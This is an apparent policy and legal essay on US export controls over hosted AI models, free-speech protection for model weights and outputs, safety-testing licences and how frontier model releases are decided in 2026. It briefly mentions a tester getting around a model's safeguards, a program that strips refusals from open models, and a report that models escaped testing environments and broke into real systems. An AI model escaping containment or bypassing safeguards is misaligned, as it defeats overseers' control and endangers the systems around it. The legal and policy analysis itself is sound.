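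The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the Commerce Department might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers and any use of the running model.

Model weights fit export-control law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

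A model's answer might also qualify if it explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, because it could be information necessary to produce a controlled item, and the user has clearly received it. This seems the soundest theory for controlling some answers, but it supports banning only those answers, not a whole model that also does harmless work such as drafting contracts. Commerce's letter named the models and did not identify the controlled items they would help someone make. Rozenshtein argues that to justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

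Commerce's past guidance weighs against treating access itself as an export. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

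Commerce's best reply is *distillation*, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software, which companies usually distribute as object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer count as a transfer of the model.

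The essay also suggests that Anthropic might claim the exclusion for published software. That claim looks difficult to make because, although almost anyone could buy access to Fable, no customer received software to pass on.

### The reasons given, and the Legion lawsuit

David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had used a narrow technique to find a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government did not publish evidence that would settle the dispute. Anthropic was also suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so some observers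 suspected that officials had singled it out.

On 26 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which gave "appropriate safeguards" as the reason and did not mention Fable 5. Access to both models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

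By then Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had sued the government. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian programmers working from Canada. In the suit, filed in Washington on 23 June, Legion asked a judge to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order suspending it in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

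Legion argues that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, including under the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also argues that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from presidential sanctions. That protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce cited, so the first argument looks stronger. But courts give Commerce great freedom. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* quotes a federal appeals court that called Commerce's decisions about what to list "in effect judicially unreviewable".

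No ruling had been publicly reported by early December. Since access has returned, the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide, much as the Amsterdam court told Fouchier. American judges are more suspicious of that argument when a defendant has stopped voluntarily and could start again, so Legion may still get an answer. Until a court gives one, companies cannot be sure whether another letter could shut down a hosted model overnight.

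On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed a different boundary in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public in papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that exporters must register transfers of listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft's treatment of foreign access is close to the position BIS held before June. China's best-known models are open, so the exemption for public technology would leave those already released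 outside the new controls.

### When safety testers need a licence

The June shutdown also cut off the UK government's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel had warned six months earlier that export law could obstruct such testing even without a special directive.

Testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it to design pathogen sequences or laboratory protocols, trying to get round its refusals, and recording what it produces. Many of the best people for this work are foreign. If a British tester in San Francisco reads an answer containing controlled technology, the American colleague who shared it may have made an export to Britain. The exclusion for published information often does not help, because companies keep test results confidential and a model can combine public facts into something new.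 A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. Companies can wait for the licence, leave out the foreign experts, or risk breaking the law.

The Commerce rules are probably the smaller obstacle, at least for allies. Britain, Canada and the EU countries belong to the Australia Group, so their testers can see some of the material without a licence. The State Department's rules have no comparable relief for biological agents and could apply even to an informal conversation with a British colleague about how a model might help weaponise anthrax. Commerce also forbids Americans to help develop biological weapons anywhere in the world, and Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a tester who gets a model to describe the steps might fear prosecution. They think such a prosecution would be wrong, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security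 has not said so explicitly.

They do not describe any test that a company abandoned for these reasons. Their best evidence that the problem is real is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, but it had little reason to invent this particular complaint.

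Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to issue guidance that confirms that genuine safety testing is legal, explains which licences to use and guarantees a quick answer. They also propose a safe harbour that would let approved organisations work with foreign experts without a licence for each exchange. The departments could limit the safe harbour to people from low-risk countries, require staff screening and have the organisations keep records for government audits. This would be a sensible use of a person control, because it would take some account of who the tester is and what the work is for, instead of nationality alone. They would keep export controls on model outputs. A developer that might be liable when its model gives controlled information to foreign users has a reason to test the model carefully before releasing it.

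### Protection for speech, or a reward for early release

The exclusion for published information protects speech. Without the part that covers manuscripts, American virologists could be required to get an export licence before submitting a paper, as Fouchier was, and a court would probably treat that as a licensing system for papers. But the exclusion protects only speech that the author offers to everyone. A scientist who sends a dangerous protocol to twenty vetted laboratories abroad may need a licence, while one who posts it online does not. The same applies to a safety tester who shares a dangerous answer from a model. This is backwards from a security point of view, because sharing with a few vetted recipients is less risky than posting online.

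In biology, it can be partly defensible to worry more about a private exchange than about a publication, particularly when defenders can read the publication too. Someone who privately coaches a foreign weapons laboratory can answer questions and correct mistakes, which a published paper cannot do. Enemark cites research on weapons programmes showing that this kind of practical knowledge is hard to transfer.

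That defence of exempting published information is much weaker for model weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run them, and they work as well for a stranger as for the developer's partners. Yet the January 2025 rule exempted published weights, and China's draft would too. In June 2026 Commerce could shut down two of Anthropic's hosted models by letter in an evening, even though Anthropic could monitor users and block accounts. If Anthropic had already published the weights, Commerce could not have recalled them. There is no evidence that any developer has released weights to escape export controls, and most have stronger commercial reasons for publishing or not. But a rule that restricts hosted models and exempts published weights wrongly encourages developers to choose the option they can't reverse.

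Governments could correct much of this without changing the rules for published papers. They could let researchers share sensitive findings with vetted recipients in allied countries without losing the exclusion for fundamental research. That would have made the H5N1 channel easier to build. Controlling open weights would require more, perhaps an explicit exception like the one for firearm files. The exception would have to apply before upload, as the Dutch licence requirement applied before submission, so an American court that considered weights speech would probably treat it as a prior restraint.

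## Whether model weights, model outputs and developers' views are protected speech

By early December 2026 no American court appeared to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. The argument is hard to follow partly because "regulating AI" can mean a rule about any of five things:

- a *research paper* that explains how someone built or tested a model;
- the *source code*, the program that people write to train or run it;
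- the *weights* that come out of training;
- the *outputs*, meaning the answers that the model gives its users;
- the developer's *public opinions*, such as its views on how an army should use AI.

Papers and publicly stated opinions are speech. A government trying to stop a paper on training methods would face the same presumption against prior restraint as one trying to stop a virology paper. Since the 1990s, courts have usually treated source code as speech, though they have sometimes let governments restrict it because of what it does. The disagreement among lawyers is mostly about model weights and outputs, and both sides start from the cases on source code.

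### Three cases about computer code

In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software much like weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, and Bernstein sued. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the trial court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and suggested that even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was a kind of language.

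In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. It said that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, not what it expressed. The judges answered that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers, and that it does not lose protection merely because it also performs a function. They did not say how functional code would have to be to lose protection. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before they ruled. The opinion in *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

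*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, who taught a university course on computers and the law in Ohio. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, and said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

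The case most useful to regulators is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans such tools. The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that the program was speech, and said that a novel written in object code would have the same protection as one in English. But it upheld the order to take the program down, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, not any information it gave to readers.

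Courts judge a restriction of that kind by *intermediate scrutiny*. The government must have an important purpose that is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must not burden speech much more than that purpose requires. A law that singles out speech because of its content normally faces *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule, and the government usually loses. So a developer who persuades a judge that weights are speech could still lose the case.

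### Do weights express anything?

Rozenshtein thinks most developers should lose the first half too. Courts protected code because people use it to communicate with each other, and he argues that being able to learn from a thing by studying it is not enough. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the reasoning in *Junger*. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over, but that does not make a padlock speech. If it did, almost every regulation of objects would be a First Amendment case.

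This argument is more persuasive about padlocks than about numbers. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. It said that creating and disseminating information is speech, and a prescription database is information that nobody reads as a conversation. Rozenshtein anticipates the comparison with data and accepts that a seismograph's raw output may deserve protection although it is unreadable. But he says that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and only secondarily as a description of the world.

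His next premise is that people cannot read weights. He prints a toy model's source code beside a list of its weights. Anyone with basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot follow the weights. Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights, and that some of the world's leading specialists had needed months and a great deal of computing to begin interpreting one medium-sized model.

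This premise is the most likely of his to weaken with time. Researchers who study the insides of models do examine weights, using software, much as geneticists examine a genome, and they need the actual file to do it. When a developer publishes weights to support a claim about a new training method, other scientists can check the claim in a way that a paper alone would not allow. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a 2024 comment to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency warning that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication of open models. Still, a judge would be right to consider that most people who download a popular model want to run it, not study it.

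The remaining premise, that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine, looks the strongest but proves less than it seems to. A digital recording of a speech is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read and that is useless without a machine. Courts protect the recording because of the speech people hear when it is played. If a language model's answers are speech as well, then banning the weights looks more like banning the recording than banning a padlock. Rozenshtein partly allows for this. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if the game's object code has no protection of its own, and that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models. But he thinks users rarely need the weights, because most of them use closed models or reach models through the cloud. That answer has been weaker since the export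 directive of June 2026, after which two hosted models became unavailable overnight.

Another argument for protecting weights is that developers train language models on human writing, and the models produce more writing. An essay in Lawfare about the Supreme Court's 2024 *NetChoice* decision concludes that American laws on large language models should face strict scrutiny as regulations of "pure speech". The fact that weights are derived from writing settles little by itself, since a lock-picking robot trained on locksmiths' manuals would still be a tool for picking locks. The fact that the output is writing matters more, and it makes *Corley* harder to rely on. The DVD program was dangerous because it unlocked a disc, whereas a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen is dangerous because of what the user reads. Defenders of a rule against releasing such models could describe it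 as a rule about ability, but a judge could fairly answer that the ability in question is the ability to say certain things.

The comparison with *Corley* works better for models that act. A model running as an agent can break into a company's network without anyone reading its output, so restricting its weights because of that ability targets function in the ordinary sense. The government may therefore have an easier case against releasing a model that is good at hacking than against releasing one that can supply a lot of information about virology, which is odd if epidemics are a greater worry than computer crime.

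### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that a chatbot's answer is nobody's speech. He reasons that the model has no constitutional rights, the developer did not write the answer and usually does not know the model produced it, and the user did not write it either. Video games also produce images that their designers never see, but Salib distinguishes them from chatbots because designers build a game to tell a story or create an experience, whereas developers build systems like ChatGPT to be able to produce nearly any content.

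*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes the same point with an example. Asked who the best Beatle was, ChatGPT may answer Paul even though the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is. The essay relies on a Supreme Court test under which conduct counts as communication if someone meant to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it. That test is narrower than the Court's later practice. In 1995 the justices said that protection does not depend on a clear message, because otherwise it would not cover an abstract painting or the nonsense verse of Lewis Carroll. That answers the essay's point about messages but not Salib's point about speakers, because an abstract painting still has a painter.

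In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the company behind a model is a speaker because it makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets goals for the model's behaviour and decides what it will refuse. In *NetChoice* the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about other people's posts as expression, and Barthold sees no difference in principle. But there is a difference, at least for the answers that worry a biosecurity official. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about weapons has made an editorial choice against answering them. If a user tricks the model into answering anyway, the developer can hardly claim the answer as its own message. The editorial argument therefore gives good protection to a company's decision to make its model blunt, pious or left-wing, but very little to answers the model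 gives because its safeguards failed.

Barthold also argues that model outputs can be protected even without a speaker, because Americans have a right to receive information. He cites Supreme Court decisions that recognise this right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held back a Chinese political magazine until the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the Court struck down the requirement as a burden on the addressee. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because booksellers liable for the contents of every book they stocked would offer the public fewer books. Barthold asks why it should matter that the source of information is a computer if the source does not matter in those cases.

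Salib's side can reply that a right to receive speech presupposes some speech. The Chinese magazine had human writers, even if the First Amendment did not protect them. A thermometer also gives its owner information, and nobody thinks a safety standard for thermometers raises a constitutional question. This seems right about thermometers, but readers use chatbots for much of what they once got from books and newspapers, and a government that could dictate the answers would have great power over what people know. Barthold compares a model under such control to a Soviet library whose books officials could rewrite without telling readers. The user may also be a speaker, as when someone asks a model to draft a letter to a newspaper, changes a few lines and sends it.

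The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* agrees that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. It treats models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself, and would apply intermediate scrutiny to most safety rules. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to most rules about content, and thinks that bans on AI companions for minors or on expert advice from chatbots would fail, but he leaves states narrow room to act. A tightly drafted rule that hosted models must refuse to give working instructions for a biological weapon could survive either test, because it has about as strong a purpose as a law can have and restricts honest users little. A rule against "dangerous biological information" might fail both, because it would cover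 much of what microbiology students are taught.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer prints its weights in a book. Books get the fullest protection, and the Commerce Department let Junger export encryption code on paper. But at 500 numbers to a page, a model with a trillion weights would need two billion pages, so nobody would do this except as a protest. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to weights distributed as a protest against regulation, though he thinks the government could still restrict them for an important reason unrelated to the message. A book of a much smaller model's weights would be practical, because anyone could scan it and run the model. A sensible court would then ask what the government is trying to prevent, as it would for the file, because printing the weights changes only how long it takes to copy them.

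A mathematician could publish a tiny network to prove that three artificial neurons of the simplest kind can compute "one or the other but not both", which a single one cannot. Two of the neurons each add the two inputs, which are 0 or 1. The first switches on if the total exceeds 0.5, and the second if it exceeds 1.5. The third subtracts the second's output from the first's and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5. The four input weights, two output weights and three thresholds are the whole model, and they are also the proof. People read these numbers to understand an idea, so they are speech on Rozenshtein's test. The example shows that weights are sometimes speech. But no government has a reason to ban a model this small, and the example does little to weaken Rozenshtein's claim that weights in general have no presumptive protection.

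Models of pathogen sequences are a harder case because they output sequences instead of prose. The essay on *NetChoice* excludes such models from its argument for strict scrutiny, and assumes that a protein-folding model has whatever protection scientific data generally have. That is probably less than a chatbot would get, since a sequence expresses no opinion and the user mostly wants to build or test it. But the distinction is odd on safety grounds, because a general chatbot that could design the same virus would get stronger protection for also writing prose. Scientists also publish and discuss sequences, so the right to receive information still applies to them. The government would do best to base its case on what someone could make with the model, which is the same for both systems, and not to restrict published sequences.

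In the last case, someone posts no weights, only a short program that retrains an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Under the code cases this program is speech, and Rozenshtein expressly excludes human-readable source code from his argument against protecting weights. Yet it may be the missing step for a person who already has the model on a laptop. The facts are close to those of *Corley*, where the program was of little use without a DVD and removed a protection that the manufacturer had built in. If Congress passed a narrow ban on distributing tools made to strip safeguards from dangerous models, courts might therefore uphold it. Such a ban would be hard to write, because much the same program can retrain a model on hospital records or Welsh poetry if given different data. A ban broad enough to catch every version would burden far more code than the danger justifies. The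 ban should also exempt papers that describe the method.

Under the approach in *Corley*, courts consider what the government is targeting and how much expression it incidentally restricts. This gives more sensible answers in all four cases than a rule that simply sorted material into "speech" and "not speech". Such a rule would either protect the retraining program, which may be dangerous, as fully as the nine harmless numbers, or let officials ban both without giving a reason. The weakness of the *Corley* approach, as already mentioned, is that with language models the same words sometimes carry the message and perform the harmful function.

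### Rulings on chatbots and compelled disclosure

The best-known ruling on outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager in Florida had become attached to a Character.ai chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he killed himself after a last exchange in which it urged him to come home. His mother sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claim. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", but she let it rely on its users' right to receive speech. Barthold calls the sentence about words curious and the result wrong in law. The ruling gives Salib little support, because the judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her view.

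Laws against particular uses of AI are producing more cases. In July 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to undress people. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun such tools but calls the law ridiculously overbroad. A decision could show how a court treats a ban on a software capability when the output is an image.

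xAI's challenge to a Californian disclosure law has gone further. Courts treat an order to speak as a First Amendment problem much as they do an order to be silent, which matters for AI safety because many proposed rules would make developers publish something. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers whose generative AI systems are available to the state's residents to publish a high-level summary of their training data, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Lawfare lists some of the contents: how the data relate to the system's purpose, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. xAI says that it forces the company to speak and to give away trade secrets.

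In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, not the strict scrutiny xAI wanted. The company had not described its supposed secrets precisely enough for him to protect them, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about its "generalizations and hypotheticals". The speech claim came closest to succeeding. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an order of this kind requires a likelihood of success.

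The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The Knight Institute's brief in support of transparency argues that companies keep the public from learning how influential systems work (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In 2024 the same court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The size of a dataset is not controversial in that way. If the court keeps to this distinction, a state could probably require a developer to disclose which safety tests it ran and the scores, but requiring it to declare its own model a danger to the public would be riskier.

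### When the government punishes a developer's opinions

The most important AI speech judgment of 2026 concerned a company's public statements about the army, not model weights or outputs.

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had always barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The private talks stayed polite, but both sides aired the dispute in the press. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a refusal on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply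 chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) found that this was unlawful retaliation. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

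The judge thought the government's own words showed that it was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The department's memorandum justifying the label said that the risk had risen because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The department argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept its contract term would have led to the same result without any publicity. The judge did not believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised the product and gave the company high-level security clearance. She said the department could choose another supplier but could not penalise the company for criticising it.

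A month later the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the events of the same week, when it reviewed the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a different procurement statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the main passage. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy. But the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when the talks failed, so the majority found that it was responding to the contract dispute rather than the advocacy.

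Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without reaching the speech question. She read the statute as covering sabotage and similar subversion, and so as not applying to Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

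Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from a supplier that would not accept its terms. It explains much less well why the Agriculture Department should stop too, or why a contractor should have to drop Anthropic for work unrelated to the military. The case before the Californian judge included those wider measures, which are the strongest evidence that someone wanted to punish the company as a warning to others.

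Neither court decided, or needed to decide, whether Claude's weights or answers are speech. Even if weights turn out to have no more speech protection than any ordinary product, officials may not refuse a developer a licence because it publicly criticised them. But that motive can be hard to prove. Hegseth announced his reasons on social media, whereas a more careful official with a vague power to approve or reject models could delay a critic's release for months and cite national security, leaving a court with little evidence of retaliation.

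### Licensing weights while the question is open

That danger is one reason to limit officials' discretion before courts rule on whether weights are protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway.

This would roughly mean the *Freedman* safeguards of a short deadline, a burden of proof on officials and quick review by a judge, plus a law that specifies in advance which abilities are grounds for refusal. The brief restraint that *Freedman* allows suits weights unusually well, because a developer can never take back a published file, while a short delay would at worst make a commercial release late.

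Other parts would be difficult. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and testers may be unable to meet a deadline that a judge considers short. The government would also have to prove danger, but the developer would hold most of the evidence. Developers would therefore need to have a duty to disclose test results, and the Ninth Circuit's decision in the xAI case may affect how far that duty can go. Some of the evidence would be hazardous, so judges would have to read it in private.

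Building these safeguards into a licence for weights from the start seems better than leaving them out. If courts decide that the licence regulates function and not content, the Constitution would not require many of them. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system, in that case for events in Chicago's parks, needs clear standards and access to a court but not the full *Freedman* procedure. The extra safeguards would then have slowed licensing somewhat, but they would still have made it harder to use the licence against critics. If courts decide that the licence regulates content, they would probably strike down a system without the safeguards as soon as a developer challenged it, perhaps while a dangerous model was awaiting release.

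But even when the government's system has valid procedures, a judge must still decide when a refusal is justified. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. If a court gave weights the same protection as the Pentagon Papers, officials who had met every deadline would still have to prove that the release was sure to do immediate damage. They could seldom prove that about a model that might help one of its million users do harm.

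## How the release of frontier models is decided today

No American law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model. The developer tests the model, decides whether the results are acceptable and chooses the release date. Since June 2026, the federal government has also influenced release decisions for the strongest models, under rules it has mostly kept secret. Some American states require developers to publicly explain their safety decisions, and the European Union can order a company to withdraw a model after release.

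### Company tests and thresholds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing time. OpenAI's approach was the origin of *staged release*, in which a developer widens access in steps and watches for problems in between. With GPT-2 it delayed full access by only a few months, because every stage ended with a file that anyone could download.

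Most leading developers now keep their best models on their own servers, so they can halt a release at any stage. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. All three cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons and hacking.

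A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Testers give the model a program or a practice network with known weaknesses, and the attack either works or fails. Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so developers rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work and trials with human volunteers. In one small trial, described in Anthropic's test report on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%.

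A good written plan is still far from a working weapon. Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for significant help to people with a basic technical education. It released the model with filters to block dangerous biological answers and tighter security for the weights. This possibility changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, which is how these frameworks usually work.

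The company that wants to sell a model also sets the risk threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets ambiguous results, and can revise its safety framework. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Outside researchers can publish whatever they like about these models, although a company can restrict what its own staff publish, as other employers do.

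### Vetted users, Mythos and the November pause

A filter that blocks questions about breaking into computers also blocks people whose job is to find weaknesses before attackers do. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives users who verify their identity fuller help with defensive security work. In May the European Commission got access to a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

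Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. It used tiered access for the whole model, offering it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. However, Anthropic did not have complete control over who received the model. PPC Land relays a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed American government permission to share Mythos, and that Washington opposed giving the model to other governments broadly.

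On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

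This pause on releases has no announced end date, and its length depends on how quickly the filters improve. Some coverage confused it with a delay to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that company practice is enough, because Anthropic can end the pause when it likes and no rival has to follow. Amodei has invited outside evaluators, including the testing group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to work inside the company with "employee-like access". More people can now see the evidence, though Anthropic still makes the decision. Amodei wants legislation to extend such practices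 to the industry, and has suggested that a federal standards centre could decide when a pause in training is warranted.

Models can also pose risks before they are released. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped their internal testing environments, and that some broke into real systems. Anthropic says it has since limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

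### The June order and GPT-5.6

On 5 May 2026 the federal government announced that several developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release, according to EY. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June.

The order told agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides what score makes something a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

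- ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it if the government took 60 days.

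A model's biological ability does not count towards the threshold. A model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework, even though the companies treat biological weapons as a central danger in their own frameworks. A developer may still volunteer such a model for testing under the May agreements.

The order does not restrict research papers, but the secrecy of the tests affects research indirectly. Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and anyone cleared to see the tests would have to keep them confidential.

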